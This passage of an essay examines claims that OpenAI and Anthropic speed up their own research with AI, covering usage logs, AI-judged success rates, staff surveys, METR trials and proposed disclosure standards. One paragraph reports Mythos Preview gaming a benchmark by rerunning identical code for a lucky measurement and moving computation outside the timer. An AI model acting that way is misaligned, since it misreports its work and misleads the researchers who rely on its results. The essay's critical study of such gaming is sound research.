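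The number of experiments is a measure closer to research. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with greater use of Codex, but also that its computing power had grown significantly. If a company doubles its chips and keeps its experiments the same size, each person can run twice as many without any help from AI. A five-minute check and a week-long run also count the same. The figure would be more informative if OpenAI published the computing power per experiment and the fraction of experiments that led to a change in a model.

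A drop in requests for help may be more persuasive evidence than a rise in hours or code, because it is harder to explain by wasted agent activity. Researchers at OpenAI used to post technical questions in an internal support channel, and the number of posts has dropped. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance decline, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. This suggests that agents have removed at least one real source of delay.

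In November, OpenAI listed agent use under "Inputs" but lines of code and experiments under "Outputs", next to its capability index. Researchers produce code and experiments, but both are inputs when measuring whether models are improving faster.

### Tasks that an AI classifier judged

OpenAI also tried to measure whether agents succeed. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions, estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had completed it. For the September analysis, OpenAI dropped tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't establish. This could bias the success rate upward, because a fix that passes its tests leaves a clear result, while a subtly wrong analysis may not.

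The November figures are the share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. From March to October, that share rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks changed during this time. Agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but only 25% of coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for users). If those two rates stayed the same but training-run checks grew from a tenth of the tasks to half, with inference coding making up the rest, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

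Some of the rise is probably real, since the models improved a lot between March and October. The effect on a researcher's speed depends on how much time failures waste. For example, a researcher might have a three-hour task that takes half an hour to give to an agent and check, and might have to redo every failure from scratch. At a 23% success rate, the average time would fall from 3 hours to 2.8, a speedup of 1.07. At 46%, it would fall to 2.1 hours, a speedup of 1.4. Doubling the success rate could therefore turn agents from barely worthwhile into a substantial help on such tasks without doubling anyone's output.

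These rates are also far lower than benchmark results might suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time in-house with the length that benchmark scores predict. For matched models, the predicted length was 33 times too long. For the predicted frontier of September 2026, it was 26.7 hours, 133 times the in-house figure, which works out at about 12 minutes. Part of the gap may arise because benchmark tasks are solvable and well specified, whereas a researcher may ask for something vague or impossible. Such requests are common in real research, so OpenAI's in-house rates are a better guide to its research than the benchmark predictions are.

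### The "automated research intern"

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern "according to our measurements", so it is fair to compare the claim with the measurements it published. It defines the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. When Heaven reported on the goal in March, the intern was supposed to handle tasks of a few days independently. "Under human direction" is an easier condition to meet, because it still allows a researcher to correct the agent several times.

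The definition also sets no minimum success rate, so an agent "can" carry out three-day tasks, in a sense, whether it finishes one in ten or nine in ten.

The longest tasks discussed in the text of OpenAI's September report took four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on those tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Even in October, agents completed only 35% of them unaided. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks is about a quarter lower than for two-to-four-hour tasks. If the rate fell by another quarter with each further doubling in length, agents would complete only about 20% of tasks that take three working days unaided. This extrapolation is crude, but it is hard to see how the rate for longer tasks could be higher.

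In OpenAI's defence, human interns also need correction, and some of the failed tasks were probably not well defined, so they fall outside the definition. OpenAI's agents may well sometimes complete several days' worth of well-defined work with a researcher's help. But many people will take the word "intern" to mean that OpenAI can hand an agent a project of several days and usually get a finished result, and the published data do not support that stronger reading.

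### Measures of the finished models

OpenAI's capability index comes closer to measuring the rate of progress, because agents cannot raise it just by running longer or writing more code. But when the index rises faster, it is hard to tell why. Epoch AI, whose public index gave OpenAI's its name, found that the best models gained 6 points a year on that public index before September 2024 and 14 points a year afterwards. The change came when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

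Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused that acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that the change occurred mostly at OpenAI and that progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Anthropic might therefore have been catching up on the same training methods rather than benefiting from its agents. The similar size of the two jumps does not prove this, but the slope can clearly double at either company without much research by AI.

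Another measure OpenAI has published, log-perplexity, shows a much larger change. It measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. OpenAI calculated it for 13 models since GPT-3.5, using material from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

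This number is some of the best evidence that something changed at OpenAI in 2026, because it doesn't depend on an AI judge or a survey. But the steep line covers less than a year, and a sevenfold change in slope does not mean that models become useful seven times as fast. Larger training runs also reduce log-perplexity, as does training data that looks more like OpenAI's code. Without knowing the computing power and data used for each model, nobody outside the company can work out how much of the fall came from better research, let alone from research that agents did.

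## What researchers report about their own speed

Activity logs cannot show how much the same researchers would have done without AI. The simplest way to find out is to ask them, as Anthropic has done several times. It publishes most of the results in system cards, the documents on a model's abilities and risks that it releases with each new Claude model.

### How opinions become a multiple

Anthropic's published surveys include these:

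| Published | Who answered | Self-reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2, mean over 3 |
| December 2025, in a study of how staff use Claude | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5, up from 1.2 a year earlier |
| February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Median 2, mean 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 |
| April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview | About 130 people in a Slack poll | Geometric mean of about 4 |

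The kind of average matters when answers are this spread out. If three people answer 2, 2 and 16, the median is 2, the geometric mean (the cube root of 2 × 2 × 16) is 4, and the ordinary mean is 6.7. So going from a median of 2 in February to a geometric mean of 4 in April doesn't necessarily mean that the typical answer doubled. It probably did rise a lot, though, since Anthropic reported a median of about 4 in its June essay.

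Reported gains also depend on who is surveyed. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported answers from staff who used Claude heavily, and people who gain the most from a tool tend to use it the most. For the December study, Anthropic recruited a broader group through internal channels and direct outreach, and this group reported a smaller gain. The newer model may explain part of the difference.

A bigger problem is that "more productive" can mean several things. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value. For speed, METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. For value, one of its questions was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on how the value question was worded.

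METR gives an example in which AI speeds up a person's work much more than it advances their research. An academic spends 10% of the week using AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works as usual for the rest of the week. Measured by the time the same work would have taken without AI, the academic was 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as fast. But the website adds little to the research, and the academic would never have made it without AI, so a single side project of this kind can produce a figure like Anthropic's 4.

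*Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025), a digest of the December study, reports that Anthropic's staff said they would not have done 27% of their work without Claude. If total output rose by 50% and 27% of it was new, the rise in work they would have done anyway could be as small as about 10% (1.5 × 0.73 = 1.095). The new work may still be useful. Anthropic counted 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as small fixes that people usually put off, and thinks these could add up.

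Loyalty to an employer does not seem necessary to explain high estimates. METR found its respondents mostly through GitHub, universities, social media and its own staff's contacts, and they still reported a threefold speedup. Loyalty or enthusiasm may still raise estimates from Anthropic's staff, who are rating their employer's product, often soon after getting a new version, when they are likely to think first of the tasks it has just made easy.

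METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Only two had publicly visible results from the work, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They know METR's research on how people misjudge AI's help, so they may have corrected for that bias, or overcorrected.

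### The dispute over the fourfold figure

In the system card for Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners, Anthropic described the figure of about 4 as productivity uplift "relative to zero AI assistance". The company said it took the result seriously and found it consistent with its own experience of the model. It did not include the question it had asked.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that nobody outside could tell what this meant. A fourfold uplift could mean any of these:

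- AI helps as much as if all technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.
- AI helps as much as if Anthropic had four times as many staff. This is worth less, because a larger group has to divide up the work and coordinate.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. METR's website example fits this meaning.
- AI does three quarters of the work, however one counts it.

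Redwood's own low-confidence guess for the first meaning was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. If the true value had been 4, the Redwood author's median forecast for when coding would be automated would have dropped from four years to about 1.3 years.

Anthropic itself argued that the survey did not show a doubling of progress. It estimated that a doubling through this channel would take about a 40-fold uplift, roughly ten times the survey's figure. Redwood thought about 5.3-fold would be enough. It used the same kind of formula as Cotra, with a weight of 0.55 on labour, and assumed that two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms. On those assumptions, a fourfold uplift makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast.

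The same formula gives Anthropic's 40 only if the weight on labour is about 0.25, just below the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Redwood considers plausible. With that weight, a fourfold uplift would speed up overall progress by only 27%. So either Anthropic believed that research depends much more on computing power than on people, or it did not think its staff were doing four times as much useful work. The second seems somewhat more likely to me, but both could be true.

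A February 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives some support to the lower reading. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave perhaps a 15–20% "total factor speed up", at a time when the surveyed staff's median estimate of their uplift from Opus 4.6 was 2. If he meant overall progress, this corresponds to an uplift of roughly 1.45 to 1.6 under Redwood's formula.

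Anthropic published more detail on the Mythos survey in its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7. It ran no new survey for Claude Opus 4.8, in May, and said it expected to rely more on direct measurements of acceleration and uplift.

### METR's review of the February survey

Anthropic has also cited a staff survey as evidence of a model's limits. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. The main evidence was a survey of 16 staff. METR concluded in May that the survey results gave "little evidence" about the level of risk.

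METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies a problem with the answer options in Anthropic's survey of 16 people. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, which would be alarming, Anthropic would still have recorded 16 reassuring answers.

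The form's wording also favoured reassuring answers. At the top, Anthropic told staff that their answers would help rule a higher risk level in or out. The table with the crucial question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people still gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but it did not contact people whose answers might have been too low. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, but it had only summaries.

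Anthropic then reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without automating any important field of research. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but allowed METR to publish it without redactions.

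These flaws would make a model look weaker, whereas surveying heavy users makes it look more useful. In April, Anthropic asked 18 people similar questions about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with staff, but this time it did not.

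### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

METR's doubts about surveys come largely from an experiment it ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed real tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and the developers recorded how long each one took. Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill could not explain the result.

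In an update on the research, METR (2026) reports that tasks took developers 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by about 20%. They had no AI company to promote, but their estimate of work they had just done was off by about 40 percentage points.

Correcting Anthropic's surveys for the same error gives different results depending on the method. The developers thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were really 0.84 times as fast, so their estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold speedup by 1.5 gives a speedup of 2.7. The error can also be measured in time saved. The developers thought they spent 20% less time but really spent 19% more, a difference of about 40 percentage points. A fourfold speedup means spending 75% less time, and subtracting 40 points leaves 35%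 less time, which is a speedup of only 1.5.

The trial doesn't show which of these corrections is right. It covered 16 developers and early-2025 tools, and most of the developers had less than 50 hours of experience with the tool they used. Anthropic's staff have had far more practice and may judge AI's help more accurately, but nobody has shown that they do. METR knows of no other study that has compared people's beliefs with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

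METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot.

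METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because developers kept the best cases for AI out of the trial. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also put some off. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

Suppose all of a developer's tasks take two hours without AI, and AI cuts half of them to one hour but doesn't speed up the rest. AI then saves a quarter of the developer's time. If the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, METR will measure no saving.

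Developers also often worked on something else while an agent was running, and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. METR could randomly assign developers instead of tasks, so that nobody could hold back selected tasks, but even more developers might refuse to give up AI entirely.

The follow-up overturns the popular use of the 2025 trial as proof that AI slows programmers down, because METR now believes that newer models speed developers up materially. It does not validate the surveys, though, because METR no longer trusts the method to measure the size of the speedup, and the trial came before Mythos Preview.

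### Claims of single breakthroughs

An account of a single discovery avoids the trouble with averages, but someone still has to judge how much the model contributed. In the first weeks that Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview, several claims circulated that it had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and wrote in the system card that the contributions appeared to be real, but "smaller or differently shaped than initially understood".

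Anthropic describes two ways people had misjudged who deserved credit. Some apparent discoveries were cases where an agent had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. This mistake is easy to make when a researcher chooses a method in a meeting and then has an agent try it, because a colleague who reads only the agent's work will see it write the code, run the experiments and report a gain. In other cases, the credit became less clear once Anthropic had put together the full timeline, presumably because other people's earlier work had contributed.

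The passage is useful because Anthropic had access to the people and records involved, but it leaves out the names and number of the projects. Anthropic was also using the passage to argue that Mythos Preview had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research, so it had a reason to find the contributions small. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only claims of success. The most impressive early reports will tend to look less impressive when rechecked, even if people judge AI's help correctly on average, and nobody was looking for contributions that staff had missed.

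In a test by an outside partner, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. An experienced engineer would have needed between several days and a week to find and implement those four. The result suggests that Mythos Preview could do more than carry out instructions, but the project had a clear goal and quick feedback, and the model still judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions.

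An agent's own account of its work can also mislead people. During one optimisation job, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the stable median in its notes was about 7.58. In the training-speed test behind Anthropic's 52-fold figure, it sometimes moved the computation to where the timer did not count it. Anthropic found and excluded those runs, but a busy researcher might not check for them.

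Staff may also underrate AI's part in ideas they think of as their own. Anthropic's capability index rose much faster in the run-up to Mythos Preview than it had before. The company attributed this to human research after interviewing the people responsible, who said that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic called these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public.

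## What a checkable claim would have to disclose

Anthropic's interviews about the run-up to Mythos Preview may have led it to the right answer, but nobody outside the company can check. A claim is checkable if an outsider can say what observation would show it to be false and can make that observation. When OpenAI writes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research, no result would contradict it. Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code is precise enough to be shown false, but only by someone with access to the company's code records.

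Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had the same weakness. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as Anthropic's internal tests of AI research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

A developer can show its records to an independent evaluator instead of the general public. If the evaluator is allowed to publish its conclusions, everyone else has to trust the evaluator, but no longer has to rely on the developer's word alone.

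Twelve disclosures would make most claims about faster AI research checkable, and each one guards against a particular mistake.

### The quantity, the period and the people

A developer has to say what quantity its claim is about, or readers will mistake a rise in activity for faster progress. OpenAI asked its researchers an unusually definite question about what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power.

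If 40% of the staff is the most they would give up to keep the agents, 60% of the team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them. Agents then multiply the team's labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. To compare this with the answer about computing power, suppose discovery depends equally on labour and computing power, as in Cotra's model. Losing 40% of the staff would then cut the pace of discovery to √0.6, or 77%, of what it was, and losing 30% of the computing power would cut it to √0.7, or 84%. So agents would make discovery 1.29 times as fast according to the staff answer and 1.20 times as fast according to the computing answer. These are still opinions, but they roughly agree, and a reader can see what they mean.

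Stating the baseline and its dates stops a developer from choosing an unusually slow period for comparison. Suppose a capability index rose by 4 points in 2023, 8 in 2024 and 6 in 2025. A gain of 12 points in 2026 would be three times the 2023 gain, one and a half times the 2024 gain and twice the 2025 gain.

Readers also need to know whose work the figure covers. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. If half of a group use agents for ten hours a day and the rest never do, a developer could report an average of either five hours per person or ten hours per user.

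Log coverage matters for a similar reason. OpenAI's measures capture most but not all coding-agent use, because the tools change quickly. If a company's logs went from capturing 60% of agent use to 90%, recorded use would rise by half even if staff used agents as much as before.

A checkable claim would have to disclose growth in computing power and staff over the same period, so that readers can judge how much of a rise might have happened without AI. In OpenAI's November report, for example, contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77% from January to September. OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. Without that explanation, many readers would have attributed the rise to AI agents.

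### How agents' work is chosen and judged

Researchers tend to give agents the tasks they expect agents to finish, so a success rate on delegated tasks doesn't apply to the rest of the work. The rate can even fall while agents complete more work. Suppose staff delegate 20% of their work and agents succeed at 60% of it, completing 12% of the total. With a better model, staff delegate half of their work, including harder tasks, and the success rate falls to 45%. Agents now complete 22.5% of the total, almost twice as much as before. A developer should therefore report how much work staff kept for themselves and how they decided what to keep.

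It should also say who judged success and how often the judge was wrong. Suppose an AI judge recognises 95% of real successes. It wrongly passes 5% of an older agent's failures, which are easy to spot, and 30% of a newer agent's failures, which look more convincing. If the agents really succeed 20% and 25% of the time, the judge will report these rates:

- Older agent: 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 23%
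- Newer agent: 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 46%

Those are the rates OpenAI published for two-to-four-hour tasks in March and October. The error rates are invented, and it would be surprising if the judge had become so much worse. But to rule that out, people would have to re-rate a sample of each model's work by hand.

Anthropic checked one of its judges, a Claude model, for bias by including moments when the researcher had chosen well, to see whether the judge would still rate Claude's suggestion as better. It usually did not. This is good evidence against a blanket preference for Claude, but it does not give an error rate, because nobody established which suggestions were better.

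A checkable claim needs separate figures for failures and human corrections, because an agent that succeeds after five corrections may have taken more time than it saved. Some failures are found only later, so a success rate calculated within a day of the work will miss them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording each defect in AI-made work, how serious it was, and whether staff found it during review, before the work went into use or afterwards.

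The developer should name the internal model its staff used and say when they got it. Otherwise readers may attribute the result to a model they can try. In its August risk report, Anthropic compared its released models with an unreleased one it called "Model 2". thezvi points out that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Someone who judged Anthropic's internal speedup by its public models could easily have underestimated it. The date also helps readers see when a new model may have raised a figure such as OpenAI's spending on agents.

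### Uncertainty, credit and repetition

A claim should include a range, because without one readers will treat the difference between 1.9 and 2.1 as meaningful when it may be noise. It should give both the usual statistical interval and the range of results from other methods of analysis, since the interval doesn't account for the choice of method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4.

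A developer should also explain how it estimated AI's share of any acceleration, including who made the estimate and from what records, because the same overall speedup is compatible with different contributions from AI. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. If models improve at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, they would have improved at 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so the progress multiplier is 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67. If AI accounts for only 30% of the increase, the multiplier is 2 ÷ 1.7, or 1.18.

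Finally, the developer should publish the same measures on a fixed schedule, so that bad quarters appear as well as good ones. Suppose it tracks ten measures, and each independently has a 10% chance of doubling in a given quarter for reasons unrelated to progress. The chance that at least one doubles is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%. A developer that can choose which measures to publish, and when, will therefore often have something impressive to announce.

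### A vague claim rewritten

"AI makes us several times faster" contains almost none of this. With invented numbers, a checkable version might read:

> From January to June 2027, AI help made our best model improve about 1.3 times as fast as it would have without AI (likely range 1.1 to 1.5). The model gained 9 points on a fixed set of 40 benchmarks, compared with an average of 5 points per half-year in 2023 and 2024. Our computing power for research grew by 60%, against 50% per half-year in the earlier period, and our research staff by 10%, against 15%. Three reviewers read the records of our 20 largest improvements and credited AI with half of the extra 4 points. Their estimates ran from 30% to 65%. Our logs capture 93% of agent use by the 640 people in our research organisation, who used an older model until 9 February and Model X after that. They chose which tasks to delegate, and gave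 agents 30% of their work, measured by the time it would take a person. An AI judge rated a random sample of 500 delegated tasks and found that agents finished 38% alone and 27% after human correction, and failed at 35%. When engineers re-rated 200 of the tasks, the judge had passed 8% of the failures and rejected 5% of the successes. We will publish the same figures every January and July. An outside evaluator drew the samples, and may rerun the benchmarks, inspect the records and publish any disagreement.

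The headline figure follows from the other numbers. Half of the extra 4 points is 2, so without AI the model would have gained 7 points instead of 9, and 9 ÷ 7 is about 1.3. If the evaluator reran the benchmarks and found a gain of only 6 points, that would undermine the claim, because the multiplier would be only 1.2 even if AI were credited with the whole extra point.

The 7 points remain a judgment that no observation can settle, but a reader who distrusts the reviewers can substitute another share. For example, crediting AI with 20% of the extra points gives a multiplier of 1.1. The rewritten claim is much less exciting than "several times faster", which may be one reason developers rarely write this way.

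### Three reports against the list

The table grades three of the main publications of 2026. "September" marks a grade based on OpenAI's earlier report, which its November report updates. A dash means no grade. The items on delegated tasks hardly apply to Anthropic's risk report, whose main claim is about research as a whole.

| Item | Anthropic's essay, June | OpenAI's report, November | Research section of Anthropic's risk report, August |
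|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity claimed | Partly: defines several measures, but not "much faster" | Yes: share of tasks agents finish unaided | Yes: overall speedup |
| Baseline and dates | Partly: uses both 2021–2025 and 2024 | Yes: March and October 2026 | Partly: a rule in Anthropic's policy |
| People and work covered | Partly: calls a mean "the typical engineer" | Yes (September): the whole research organisation | — |
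| Log coverage | Partly: admits gaps, not their size | Partly (September): "most, but not all" | — |
| Growth in computing power and staff | No | Partly (September): computing power grew "significantly" | — |
| Choice of tasks | Partly: explains it for the 129 detours | Partly: warns that the mix may have changed | — |
| Judge and error rate | Partly: a Claude judge and one bias check | Partly (September): an AI classifier | — |
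| Failures and corrections | Partly: combines the two | Yes (September): separates them | — |
| Internal model and date | Yes | — | Partly: a code name |
| Uncertainty | Partly: caveats without ranges | Partly: caveats | Partly: an upper limit |
| Credit to AI | No | No: gives no progress multiplier | — |
| Fixed series | Partly: 21 quarters of code, no promise of more | Partly: new method, no date for the next update | Partly: February's version relied on a survey |

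Anthropic's essay is weakest on computing power, staff and credit, which readers need to know about to judge whether more activity has led to more progress. Its figures for code and task success are fairly well documented, and readers can learn a lot from them about how much Claude does at Anthropic. Its least supported claim is that AI "already makes Anthropic move much faster".

OpenAI comes closest to publishing a fixed series, with two reports in under three months. It applied its updated method to both March and October, so the rise between those months isn't simply an effect of the change in method. But the new rates don't continue the series it published in September.

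In the risk report, Anthropic made the most useful kind of claim, a limit on the overall speedup, but worded it so loosely that readers could learn little from it. The public version put the speedup at "not yet" a factor of 2, which would also be true of a speedup of 1.2. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also found it plausible that the true value exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

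### Proposals for standard measures

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what follows from it. They rate how easy each would be to collect and how much it might reveal to competitors. Several would fill gaps in the published evidence:

- Software on researchers' computers could record how they divide their time, including how long they spend directing agents and reviewing their output. This would replace guesses such as Thomas Kwa's, that coding used to take half of a researcher's time.
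- Developers could report how they divide computing power between training, experiments, their own agents and customers.
- They could calculate how much less computing power they need each year to reach a given benchmark score. This tracks progress directly but does not show what caused it.
- They could list the actions that agents may take without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run.

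Another measure is the capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes to computing power. It is easy to calculate from a company's accounts but ambiguous on its own. Suppose a developer spends $600 million on computing power and $400 million on everything else, and a year later spends $1.4 billion and $600 million. Its capital share rises from 60% to 70%. If the extra $800 million of computing power went to agents, they have probably taken over some work. If it went to a larger training run, the rise is not evidence of automation. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the capital share together with the breakdown of computing power.

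The paper rates that breakdown as highly sensitive, and staff surveys and benchmark scores as low in sensitivity. Developers can publish surveys and scores most comfortably, but these are also the easiest evidence to slant. The paper suggests that governments collect some of the sensitive measures in confidence and perhaps release only industry totals. Those totals would help a government follow the pace of automation, but nobody could use them to test one company's claim.

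Epoch AI modelled its taxonomy of AI research tasks on O*NET, a long-established system for classifying work of all kinds. In September, OpenAI used the taxonomy to sort its agents' output. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and by August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. If Anthropic used the same categories, readers could compare the two companies phase by phase. They would still be comparing amounts of text unless the developers also weighted the work by human time, as Anthropic did in its own September proposal.

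OpenAI wants shared standards of measurement too, and has twice called for developers to publish indicators of recursive self-improvement.

METR made narrower recommendations about staff surveys after reviewing Anthropic's February risk report. It asked for larger samples, different framing and finer answer options, and for other evidence that would give earlier warning. METR has also published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Research speed affects that risk because faster progress leaves less time to make each model safe.

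The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would go much further. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses the group's plan for a deal between the United States and China, under which anyone could see almost anything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Almost every claim about AI research would then be checkable. But developers would also lose nearly all their trade secrets, so the plan depends on a treaty that does not exist and does little to help check the claims companies make now.

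### Objections to fixed measures

Once a measure matters, people have a reason to improve the measure rather than what it is meant to measure. A team that wants a higher success rate can give its agents easier tasks. Benchmark questions can leak into training data, as Chan and colleagues warn. Similarly, it is hard to tell whether training made models behave as intended or merely taught them to game the tests of their behavior, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.

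Publishing several measures together makes it harder for a developer to inflate its results, because tricks that improve one measure often worsen another. Choosing easier tasks raises the success rate but lowers the average task length. Running more agents raises total agent hours but also the cost of each finished task. If an outside evaluator draws the sample, the developer also can't pick its successes afterwards.

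Fixed measures go out of date as well. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and METR found that Mythos Preview was near the limit of what its existing tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In July, METR (2026) described further weaknesses in tests of AI research. Most have no human score for comparison, or only one from people given 8 or 40 hours, and agents may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve a highly optimised frontier system.

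Developers will therefore have to replace their measures from time to time. They can keep results comparable over time by using the old and new methods side by side for a while. If the old method gives a success rate of 40% for October and the new one gives 46%, readers know that six points of the apparent improvement come from the change in method. Statistical offices do much the same when they revise a price index.

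A more serious objection is that the measures might barely change when it matters most. Chan and colleagues note that AI could take over nearly all research tasks while progress is still limited by one that people do, such as setting the overall direction. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and AI has cut 90 of them to 5 while people still need the other 10. The project now takes 15 days, which is 6.7 times as fast. If AI then does the last part in 1 day, the project takes 6 days, which is 16.7 times as fast as it was originally. This last step raises the automated share of the original work only from 90% to 100%, but it makes the project 2.5 times as fast. The share alone doesn't show most of that change, which is a good reason to publish a measure of progress beside it.

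Developers would also collect most of the data themselves. They might define tasks differently, or understate automation because they fear government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations run the surveys under a common protocol and confirm some of the results.

Voluntary disclosure may also put candid developers at a disadvantage. OpenAI reported that its agents succeed at only 25% of inference coding tasks, a figure critics can quote. When Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor at Google DeepMind, he gave critics no number to attack. A developer that discloses everything on the list while its rivals keep making vague claims will probably look like the slowest, so the case for a common standard is stronger than the case for any one company going first.

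## What outsiders can test without access

Although developers disclose little, outsiders can experiment on the models they release. These tests can show whether a claimed speedup is possible, but not whether it is happening. For example, the claim that Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code would not be credible if no released model could write working code. Released models write code well, so the claim is plausible, but outsiders can't see what Anthropic's staff do with them.

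A failed test also does not rule out a speedup, because an agent that fails at whole research projects can still save a researcher a lot of time on the engineering. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in its *Technical primer* that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Any current speedup therefore probably comes mostly from AI assisting researchers, which tests of fully independent agents do not measure.

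### Agents left to do research alone

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one people recently invented. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip), cut off its internet access, and asked it for a new method that would beat a strong existing one.

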